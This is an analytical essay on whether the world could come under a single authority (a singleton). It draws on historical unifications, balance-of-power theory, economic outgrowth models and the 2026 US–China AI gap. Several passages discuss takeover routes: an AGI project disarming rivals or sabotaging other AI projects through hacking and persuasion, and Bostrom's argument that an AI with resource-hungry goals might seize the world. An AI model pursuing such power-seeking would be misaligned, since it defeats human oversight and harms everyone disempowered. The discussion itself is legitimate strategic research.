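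States also have less room for the kind of growth that produced the records. Past empires often became the largest yet by claiming steppe, desert or tundra, and states have now divided up all such land on Earth outside Antarctica. Taagepera concluded that any new record "will have to come from someone else's hide", whether by conquest or by voluntary merger. The area curve up to 1925 therefore partly reflects states claiming land that no state had held.

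*Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* observes that the European system of states has been exceptionally resistant to unification by a single empire. Instead, it had a series of leading states, the Dutch in the seventeenth century, the British in the nineteenth and the United States in the twentieth, each larger relative to the whole system than the one before. The paper treats this, together with the growth of international organisations since the Napoleonic Wars, as slow movement towards a global state. But it also notes that decolonisation spread the European system across the globe. Almost everywhere, independent states with rivals replaced the fallen empires.

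Taagepera wrote that extrapolation is not prediction, and that nobody had yet explained quantitatively what produces the exponential trend. His 1997 curves reach a single polity around the year 3800 by area and 4300 by population. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* updated these dates in 2024 to 3700 and 5000. The gap between the two dates thus grew from 500 years to 1,300 with less than thirty years of further history and some revision, which suggests that the dates deserve little weight.

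### The last merger

Even if the trend toward fewer polities is reliable, it might stop just short of one. Polities have often merged because of an outside power. *Political Integration without Warfare*, a comment on Carneiro's work, agrees with him that government over several communities usually begins with conquest or the threat of it, but adds that communities sometimes unite because a powerful neighbour threatens to subjugate them. In a future world of three blocs, two might combine out of fear of the third. The two blocs that remained would have no outside power to fear, so they could not combine for the same reason. The number of polities could thus fall from half a million to 193 and eventually to two, as the trend predicts, and the singleton hypothesis could still be false.

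Carneiro's view of sovereignty makes this problem harder. In a 1970 passage that appears in *Sociocultural Systems*, he rejected theories of voluntary state formation because of "the demonstrated inability of autonomous political units to relinquish their sovereignty" without overriding outside pressure. In his 2005 lecture he left open whether a world state would come about by conquest or consent, but in an interview published with it he said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If he is right, the final step to a world state has to be conquest or surrender to the threat of it.

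The lack of an outsider would not prevent conquest, because each of the last two powers would be an outside threat to the other. The loser would have nowhere to go, as in the valleys of Peru. But this threat also gives both powers a reason to arm, and with nuclear weapons even the weaker one might deter conquest.

A shared danger might also lead states to unite, as a common enemy can. Bostrom's example is a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, which could convince people that they need a common authority. However, a small state that stays out of a defensive alliance may be conquered, whereas a state that stays out of a climate treaty still benefits from other states' emissions cuts. Where holding out is safe and even profitable, the last few powers may each wait for the others to act instead of uniting.

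Several regions, including China, were once nearly closed systems of rival states that ended up under one ruler. They are only partial tests of whether the last merger, into a single world political unit, would happen, because the rulers who united them still had foreigners beyond the frontier.

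## How often have rival states ended up under one ruler?

Conquest has united whole regional systems of states many times. A regional system is a group of states that trade, negotiate and fight mainly with one another, such as the kingdoms of ancient China. Each system is a small-scale test of whether conquest could produce a singleton, because several independent powers compete and either one conquers the rest or they stay divided. According to one of the most influential theories in international relations, the would-be conqueror should almost always fail.

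### The theory that conquerors get stopped

In balance-of-power theory, states live under anarchy, so each must see to its own survival. When one state grows strong enough to threaten all the others, they have reason to ally against it, build up their own armies, and copy whatever made it strong. The would-be conqueror either foresees this and holds back or loses to the coalition. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who gave the theory its standard modern form in 1979, thought it applied wherever states live under anarchy and want to survive. The political scientist Robert Gilpin stressed a different obstacle, the rising cost of expansion. Armies weaken with distance from home and conquered peoples resist, so beyond some point each new province costs more than it brings in. If these obstacles always held, a multipolar world would return to balance after every attempt at conquest.

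Most of the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe, where Napoleon and Hitler both lost to coalitions. But scholars had built the theory to explain Europe, so Europe's history can't show that it holds everywhere. Nine scholars therefore tested it on other systems of states in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The book's cases include the Middle East under Assyria (900–600 BC), the Greek cities facing Persia in the fifth century BC, India (about 600–232 BC), China before its unification in 221 BC, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, the Americas (1400–1800) and East Asia (1300–1900).

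Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". This is strong evidence against the theory but weaker evidence for the singleton hypothesis, because a world hegemon in their sense need not be a singleton. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they class a system as hierarchical if one power dominates most of it. One of their examples of hierarchy is Ming China's loose authority over Korea and Vietnam, which both kept their own governments.

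Other scholars had also come to doubt the theory, partly because no military alliance formed against the United States after 1991. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four recent books and concluded that together they gave strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he wrote that a weak version might survive if it kept Waltz's account of why states balance but dropped his predictions about the result. The theory still has prominent defenders. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, applied it to other countries' reactions to threats from Donald Trump.

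### How many regions have united

The political scientist David Wilkinson charted how civilisations from Mesopotamia to Peru alternated between systems of rival states and universal empires, which had absorbed all the rival states in their region. *World State Formation* (Chase-Dunn, 1990) reports that Wilkinson counted about 23 universal empires, which lasted around 200 years on average, and 32 systems of rival states. He could estimate durations for only fifteen of those systems, which lasted from 60 to 1,748 years, with an average of about 380.

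These figures multiply out to about 4,600 years of universal empire and 5,700 years of rivalry, even before adding the seventeen systems he could not date. Unification was therefore common, but division was more common. Usually, a universal empire eventually displaced the rival states. In most cases rival states later returned, and sometimes another empire displaced them. This record fits Bostrom's 2005 wording much better than his 1998 claim of a permanent singleton.

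Chase-Dunn objects that Wilkinson uses only two categories, which puts a region divided between two huge empires in the same category as one with a dozen equal states. A third category would leave fewer systems that were truly multipolar. Wilkinson's strict line suits the singleton hypothesis, though, because a world with two huge empires has no single authority at the top. Another of Chase-Dunn's objections is harder to dismiss. Wilkinson treats the contest between states as essentially the same for 5,000 years, whereas Chase-Dunn thinks the rise of capitalism changed how political power concentrates. If Chase-Dunn is right, the ancient cases are a poor guide to the modern one.

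The present system is the longest-lived on Wilkinson's list. He counts Europe and the Middle East as parts of a single system and dates its current period of division from AD 235, when Roman power broke down, so that period has now lasted almost 1,800 years.

### Why balancing fails

Kaufman and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why states may fail to stop a conqueror. The first is that stopping one benefits every threatened state, including those that don't fight, so each would prefer to leave the war to its neighbours. Some may do better by joining the stronger side for a share of the spoils. The second is that states may find it hard to tell which of them is the threat. If several are ambitious, a coalition that defeats the strongest may clear the way for the next. The third is that the conqueror may have reformed its army and government in ways its rivals can't easily copy, because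 reform takes power and income from nobles and officials, who therefore have strong reasons to block it.

In a 1997 article, Stuart Kaufman described forces that push a system of states towards consolidation or fragmentation. Better administrative techniques let rulers hold larger territories. Attachment to a local identity favours fragmentation, because people who have it resist foreign rule more fiercely and rebel more often. This attachment has become much stronger since ancient times. The political scientist Robert Jackson argued that nationalism and the principle of national self-determination were critical in breaking up Europe's colonial empires.

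Weaker states do sometimes ally against the strongest, as balance-of-power theory predicts. Motin (2024) found that the two weaker powers usually did this in three old systems that each had three main powers: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth. But if one of the three suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race each other for its territory. Both Chinese systems still ended in unification, under the Jin dynasty in 280 and the Sui in 589, so an alliance that works for decades may only delay unification.

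### Qin and the unification of China

The best-documented unification took place in ancient China. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) dates China's system of great powers from 656 BC, when the state of Qi led an alliance against Chu, to its south. For more than three centuries, events closely followed balance-of-power theory. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate the others and failed, some because of hostile alliances and others because they overreached or split. Qin, on the western edge, was not among them, and it lost a large area of strategic land to Wei between 419 and 385 BC.

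From 356 BC, Qin's rulers reorganised the state. They removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. The administrative hierarchy ran from prefectures through counties, townships and villages to individual households. The state gave land to every registered man and taxed away almost everything above subsistence. Every man also owed military service. Soldiers who won could earn land, honours and servants, while those who deserted or surrendered faced torture and death. Most of these measures came from other states, especially Wei, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

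Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those. Its victims and their neighbours responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it, but not decisively.

The other six states' attacks on one another made up 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were fighting. They also focused on Qi when Qin was the greater long-term threat. Qi was at least as strong as Qin until 288 BC, and an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. Only then was Qin clearly the greatest danger, and by then most of the other states were too weak to rebuild. Qin made recovery harder by killing large numbers of captured soldiers.

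Qin's rulers also lied and paid bribes to divide their enemies. In 312 BC, when Chu and Qi were allies and the two strongest states, Qin's king offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu agreed but received only six li. Chu's furious king launched two badly planned campaigns of revenge and lost both, and Qi did not intervene.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the Chinese state system. Ten years later, an alliance under a single general from Wei still drove its army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after this. Qin conquered the remaining six states between 230 and 221 BC and turned them into prefectures and counties. It could do so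 partly because they already had working bureaucracies to take over.

The Qin dynasty fell to rebellions in 206 BC, fifteen years after its last conquest. The Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire using Qin's administrative system.

### Europe after Rome

Rome united the Mediterranean and much of Europe, but no later ruler reunited them after the western empire collapsed in the fifth century. The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), traces this partly to the decay of taxation. The kings who followed Rome in the west increasingly paid their warriors in land. This left the kings without the money for large standing armies and made nobles, bishops and towns strong enough to resist them. Scheidel also points to western Europe's distance from the steppe, the grasslands of inner Eurasia. Mounted nomads repeatedly threatened or conquered northern China, which encouraged large states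 there, but they seldom reached western Europe.

Hui's account of Europe begins in 1495. France and the Habsburgs, the first European powers in this period to seek domination, paid for their wars in ways that weakened them. They hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous cost and sold public offices. When the money ran out, as it often did, the mercenaries mutinied. Repaying the loans used up future taxes, and a king had to pay large compensation to take back an office he had sold. Most wars ended with borders close to where they had started. France had earlier acted more like Qin. In 1445 Charles VII created Europe's first standing army and raised taxes steeply, but his successors found it easier to borrow money and hire mercenaries.

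The French Revolution replaced these arrangements with conscription, national taxation and promotion on merit. Hui thinks that by 1810 Napoleon had nearly put Europe on China's path to unification. But his allies supplied half of the 600,000 men he led into Russia in 1812. Qin's king had reportedly raised as many men against Chu from Qin's people alone, although France had about 25 million inhabitants and all the Warring States together had perhaps 20 million. Napoleon needed the states he had beaten as allies, so he couldn't destroy their armies as Qin had. Prussia, Austria and Russia rebuilt their armies and turned on him, while Britain used its superior credit to draw his allies away.

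On this account, Europe stayed divided both because of the balance of power and because its would-be conquerors were badly organised. The explanation is incomplete, because Europe had already been divided for a thousand years when France and the Habsburgs began hiring mercenaries. Scheidel's argument about taxation better explains the division in those earlier centuries.

Many people instead attribute the contrast with China to geography, since mountains and seas divide Europe into separate regions. Hui is sceptical because the lands that Qin united also contain major mountain ranges and rivers, which had helped separate states to form there. Kaufman and colleagues likewise found no consistent effect of geography across their cases. Mountains may have kept Greece divided, but the Medes united mountainous Iran, and the city-states of flat Mesopotamia resisted absorption about as strongly as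 the Greek ones.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng reached a different answer in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). They divided the map into small cells, treated each as an independent state, and simulated wars between neighbours. States with more productive land were more likely to win, and rugged terrain made conquest harder. In the simulations, China tended to unite and Europe tended to stay divided. Terrain alone was enough to produce this difference, but so was northern China's large block of fertile land, which has no equivalent in Europe. The model fits Africa and the Americas less well.

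China still unites in the simulation, even though the simulation leaves out reforming ministers, bribes and gullible kings. Hui's history describes many moments when the outcome could have changed, but the simulation suggests that if Qin had failed, another state might well have united China later. The simulation shows only that geography could have been enough to unite China, not that it was the actual cause.

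### From a region to the globe

If the economists are right about fertile cores, the modern world resembles Europe more than China. Its wealth and population are concentrated in several large centres, above all North America, Europe, and South and East Asia, with oceans or high mountains between many of them. The political scientist John Mearsheimer holds that anarchy drives great powers to seek as much power as they can get, but he argues that the oceans prevent any state from dominating the globe. A state can dominate its own region, but the "stopping power of water" makes it extremely hard to conquer and control distant ones.

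Jebari and Adler reply that Mearsheimer is far too pessimistic about what technology can do. The British Empire came closest to global hegemony, but it struggled to project decisive force against great powers far from Europe. Since then states have acquired nuclear-powered fleets, military satellites, long-range drones and cyber weapons, so a future hegemon would be able to project force much farther than Britain did. A sea's effect also depends on who is crossing it. The Aegean seriously hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, but the Romans turned the whole Mediterranean into a route as useful to them as their roads.

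This reply shows that oceans are not a permanent barrier, but most of the items on Jebari and Adler's list would help a state watch or strike a distant country more than govern it. Qin kept its conquests because its officials could register households, collect taxes and raise troops there. A power that could hit any target on Earth would still need to make people on other continents obey, by occupation, through local allies or by a threat that nobody could resist. Mearsheimer's claim is more reliable for ordinary armies than for a case where one side gains a large enough technological lead.

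Regional conquests also differ from a global one because they left outsiders beyond the frontier. Rome ruled its own system but still faced the tribes of Scotland and Germany and the powerful Parthian Empire in the east. Qin's first emperor kept fighting beyond his new frontiers, and the burden on his subjects helped to bring down his dynasty. None of these conquests removed every independent power within reach, so on Bostrom's own terms there have been no successful cases.

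Outside powers could also keep a system of states divided. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe stayed divided because new powers from its edges, above all Russia and later the United States, joined the contest whenever one state threatened to win it. A system that already covers the Earth has no outside powers left to join, so the last stage of a world conquest might be easier than the last stage of a European one.

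Some of the conditions that Wilkinson thought kept states independent have also weakened. There is no open frontier left to escape to, and modern transport has made rugged terrain less of an obstacle. Cultural variety remains, as do weapons that favour the defender, if nuclear deterrents count. Wilkinson observed that most universal empires formed when the strongest state conquered its rivals one at a time, much as Qin did. That method depends on being able to destroy each rival without unbearable losses, so a conqueror today would need a way to do this to states that can destroy its cities in return.

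## Could a technological lead let one actor dominate the world?

Anyone trying to rule the world today would face rivals who can destroy cities in retaliation, but a large enough lead in technology might overcome them. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage only if it is enough for complete world domination, which takes much more than winning wars.

People who want the United States to win an AI race usually promise something short of world domination. The LessWrong essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that they seldom use Bostrom's term. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has written of "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *the free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Either advantage could leave the world multipolar, as America's military superiority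 did after 1991.

### From a lead to a singleton

To become a singleton through a technological lead, an actor must get ahead, stay ahead for long enough, convert the lead into the power to disarm its rivals or stop them catching up, and choose to use that power. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be about 6%.

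The United States had a large technological lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It never tried to subdue the Soviet Union with them, and it's doubtful that its small early stockpile would have been enough. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) uses this case to argue that rivals have time to respond to a breakthrough. Nearly seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb test. Rivals also have an easier task than the leader, because resisting takes less power than controlling everyone.

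Bostrom thought AI might change the last step, the choice to use the power. In Wu's summary of the argument from *Superintelligence*, human organisations hold back from seizing the world because they gain little from more resources beyond some point, are unsure what would happen, and have members who disagree. An AI whose goals always benefited from more resources might have none of these reasons to stop. Wu answers that world domination might badly serve an AI with many different goals.

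AI might also make a lead easier to keep. Employees leak secrets or defect because their interests differ from their employer's, whereas the parts of an AI system could all share one goal. But secrecy wouldn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently.

It is also unclear how a leader would use its lead. *Winning arms races*, on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, describes a scenario in which the United States builds AGI and China responds with a crash programme that will succeed a year later. The United States could spend that year hacking Chinese AI projects, seeking international approval for air strikes, or licensing its technology to China to buy it off. It could also just enjoy a year of economic growth above 10%. Only the first two options would do much to stop China catching up, and both risk war.

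### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might avoid much of that risk by growing until no other economy mattered. Assadi describes two ways this could start, the more extreme being an intelligence explosion. Some conventional economic models allow something similar. If machines do all the work, output depends only on investment, and more output pays for more investment.

The milder possibility is a repeat of the industrial revolution. Assadi estimates that it raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and turned a politically marginal country into a leading diplomatic and military power. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country with about 15% of world output today, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95%.

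This comparison is too generous. To go from 1% to 15% of the world economy, Britain's economy had to become about 17 times larger relative to the rest of the world's. A country that did the same from a starting share of 15% would reach only about 75%. To reach 95%, it would have to outgrow the rest of the world by a factor of about 108.

That is still possible if a large difference in growth rates lasts. Suppose an economy with 15% of world output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After t years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

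(15 / 85) × (1.30 / 1.03)^t

The economy produces half the world's output after seven and a half years and passes 95% after about 20. By then it is 190 times its original size, while the rest of the world has not quite doubled. This result depends heavily on the rest of the world failing to match its growth rate. If everyone else also reached 30% annual growth after five years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 36%.

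Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, describes a way for a lead to widen even if every country has the same technology. Today an economy can't manufacture workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, so output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. Growth might then get faster as the economy gets larger. Davidson represents this with the equation

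Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. On this path the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

In one example, two economies that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of world output, and k is set so that they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger has 69% of the total after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 93% after sixteen. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output before year 17, so the equation must stop holding before then. Davidson expects growth to stop at the limits of technology, but thinks output might be doubling in weeks by then. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

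### What the leader would need

Trade among other countries can stop the largest national economy from outgrowing them. The United States produces about 25% of world output by Davidson's figures (which are higher than Assadi's, perhaps because they use market exchange rates). If the countries producing the other 75% traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can dominate by outgrowing the rest. Davidson estimates that Britain's gain in the industrial revolution was eightfold, about half of what Assadi's figures imply, and calculates that a similar gain would raise the United States to about 70% of world output.

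The United States and its allies already have more than half of the world economy. But a bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would be a singleton only if it could make binding decisions for its members, and they would have reason to be wary. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. A shared ideology or a binding promise might reassure them. A single country has less to fear because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

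But no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other foreign suppliers. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which still leaves the leader with more than half of world output. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up its loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its advantage.

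Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle. A leader has to discover each new technology, while its followers can buy it, take it apart or steal it. They can also learn from what the leader publishes. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. According to Davidson, this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

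American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology themselves. AI could supply expertise, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. A ban on selling AI services abroad would cost American companies a lot of money and might lose them customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if its government made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks this is most likely if a US-led bloc extends its controls on chip exports, or if a small group seizes power in the leading country.

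A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that spying would stop working once AIs did all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could get a job in a company made up of AIs. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a strict trade embargo. The argument is weaker against reverse engineering, though it answers the concern about spying well, because rivals could still take apart any robot the leader sold abroad.

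Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and would have to turn it into factories and machines before a competitor caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally bet against this because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double after AGI. He later judged it more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first.

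### The first AGI project as a world government

Growth would take years to lead to domination, even on optimistic assumptions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), published as work in progress, suggests a faster route, in which the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it.

The argument assumes that developers can make an AGI follow the instructions they intend. Someone must then choose those instructions, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would control the AGI and, through it, every later system the AGI helped to build. If an intelligence explosion quickly turned AGI into superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the entire economy, raise its own army and "bloodlessly disarm all other military powers". It could also sabotage other AI projects so that no rival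 ever caught up. Forethought describes these abilities as speculative.

Whether this happens depends on the speed, size and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Faster progress gives outsiders less time to react. Progress that continues for longer produces a more capable system. The explosion is concentrated if the project can carry it through without help from outsiders such as chip makers or cloud companies. Forethought gives no thresholds for these, and says only that nobody can currently rule out an explosion that is very fast, very large and very concentrated.

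The type of organisation matters too. A private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government has police and an army, can monitor it, and can take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless it shared its AI model. A consortium of governments would be harder to pressure because it would have more military power and fewer outside enemies, and might include every country in the chip supply chain.

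The project might also give its power away, for example by publishing the model for anyone to use. If it had been able to stop every rival before then, it would have briefly been a singleton, and the hypothesis would have come true in a world that looked much the same as before.

Forethought's argument leaves a gap between having superior intelligence and having military force. A superintelligence might design an excellent missile defence quickly, but someone would still have to build it. If factories and machines take about a year to double in number, as Davidson first estimated, other countries would have time to notice an army being built and respond. The argument is stronger if the project can win with computers alone, through hacking, persuasion or sabotage.

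### Nuclear weapons, chips and early attacks

A small economy with nuclear weapons can hold out against much larger ones, as North Korea shows. To dominate nuclear-armed rivals, even an actor with 95% of the world economy would have to destroy, disable or intercept almost every warhead they could launch.

If a rival launches 300 warheads and a defence stops each one independently with a probability of 99%, three get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is only about 5%. Even if the defence is 99.9% reliable, there is about a one in four chance that at least one gets through. The leader would also be relying on a system it had never tested in a real war.

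Deterrence may not last, though. A much richer country could keep adding interceptors, submarine-hunting drones and cyber weapons year after year, while its rival struggled to pay for countermeasures. Assadi adds that if every country learned to block nuclear missiles, an advantage in conventional weapons might again be enough to conquer the world. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents competing views on whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. Spreading that power would make a singleton harder to establish.

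Deterrence also works better against invasion than against growth. A state can credibly threaten nuclear war if foreign troops cross its border, but much less credibly if another country's economy grows by 30% for yet another year. A leader could therefore become overwhelmingly rich without provoking a nuclear attack. That wealth could fund an attempt at domination, but its rivals would remain independent powers, and the world multipolar, until the leader found a way to neutralise their weapons.

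The need for chips constrains some countries more than others. The October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain (Stewart 2026). It also cited trade data suggesting that smugglers brought about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Restricting the supply of chips can therefore slow a rival down, but some chips still get through. Restrictions would do more to stop a Chinese bid for dominance than an American one supported by the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

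Rivals that expect the leader to dominate them may act before it can. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if the United States alone developed superintelligence, China would expect to be almost totally disempowered, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. A government that expected this might resort to sabotage, or even air strikes on data centres, rather than wait. Forethought also warns that countries outside a leading project might steal its models, attack it, or neglect safety to catch up.

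The threat of an early attack is hard to time. IAPS stresses that whether the leader wins depends on the size of its lead, not on reaching a fixed level of AI. China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. If the gap widens a little every month, there is no obvious last chance to strike, and a rival may not be able to tell how wide the gap is if the leader keeps its best systems secret.

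The leader may also always have close rivals. Kokotajlo (2019) describes this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before arguing against it. On this view, progress will be continuous and spread across many projects, trade and theft will spread it further, and coalitions of slightly weaker powers will balance the strongest. The industrial revolution fits this view. Kokotajlo concedes that although it concentrated power in a few nations, there were always several of them and they kept each other in check. When Britain produced 15% of world output, France, Germany and the United States were close behind.

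### How large are the leads in late 2026?

No AI developer has a clear lead over all the others. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* later reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

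Another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows similar results at the top but a much larger gap below. Qi (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") that Fable 5.2 scored 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. It had ranked fourth in the world before Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October. Qi, who works in the AI industry, thinks the new tests are fairer because they include long and difficult engineering tasks.

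Most measures of the time gap compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also roughly indicates the gap between the United States and China.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model and the closed frontier, general ability | 93 days |
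| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model and the closed frontier | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that open and closed models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Best open-weight model and the closed frontier, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated the first two gaps by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted its estimate to data from the evaluation group METR. The largest of the Chinese gaps, from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), is in hacking, one of the abilities most useful for disabling a rival. In July, British and American government testers had found an even starker difference. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on their tests of cyberattack ability, while the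 top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Epoch AI in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A leader that wanted to disarm its rivals by hacking would face opponents with capable cyber weapons of their own.

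The gap in computing power is much wider. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to the same newsletter. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Parrack considers it more important than a research lead of a few months. The advantage is smaller between individual laboratories. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AIs are equally capable.

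The gap between the countries' models has stayed at a few months since 2024, though it should be growing quickly if that estimate is right. In Raschka's data, the main open-weight releases were 64 to 175 days behind when they came out, with no clear trend. Copying probably explains part of this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one.

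tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, therefore separate what China could achieve with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggling and espionage. A three-month gap that depends on copying could become much wider if the leader stopped selling access to its best models. It could also vanish overnight. Parrack warns that the American lead is illusory if a rival can steal the models themselves, and that the leading laboratories are not on course to be secure against a determined state.

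Published gaps may also understate the true lead because Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A project on the verge of an intelligence explosion would have strong reason to keep its best model private, so public rankings might be least informative at that point.

### What a few months would be worth

At the present pace of AI research, a three-month lead amounts to roughly one new model. The follower soon has something as good, before the leader has had time to change the balance of power. If research ran ten times faster, the same three months would contain about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. If it ran a hundred times faster, they would contain 25 years of progress, the time between the armies of 1920 and the first atomic bombs.

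The same is true of economic growth. Suppose a country starts with 15% of world output. Everyone else grows at 3% a year until the lead ends, and then grows as fast as the leader. The leader's final share depends much more on how fast it grew during the lead than on whether the lead lasted three months or a year.

| Leader's growth during its lead | Share after a 3-month lead | Share after a 1-year lead |
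|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 16% | 18% |
| Doubling every year | 17% | 26% |
| Doubling every month | 58% | 99.9% |

The middle row matches Davidson's original estimate of how fast physical capital would grow after AGI. On that estimate, a lead like today's would not bring an actor close to economic domination. It would do so only if factories could copy themselves in weeks, which nobody has shown to be possible.

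Software has no such delay. A project with a three-month lead would only need to stop its rivals' AI research in that time and keep it stopped. It could then take as long as it liked to build factories, armies and missile defences. This is probably the most realistic way for a lead of months to produce a singleton, but the leader would have to cripple the AI programmes of nuclear-armed states, perhaps repeatedly, without provoking retaliation that it couldn't yet block.

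## Could states agree to create a single authority?

A world authority created by agreement would not have to disarm nuclear powers by force. In this scenario, shared dangers grow, treaties and other partial measures fail to contain them, and a catastrophe makes the failure plain. States then accept an authority that can enforce its decisions.

The last step to a singleton is much harder than signing a treaty, because the United States and China would both have to accept a body that could overrule them and give up the means to resist it later.

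### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the fullest account of why shared dangers might grow. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could put it back. In his main thought experiment, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world.

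The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for three features of today's world:

- States cannot reliably stop crimes before they happen.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
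- People and governments have very varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

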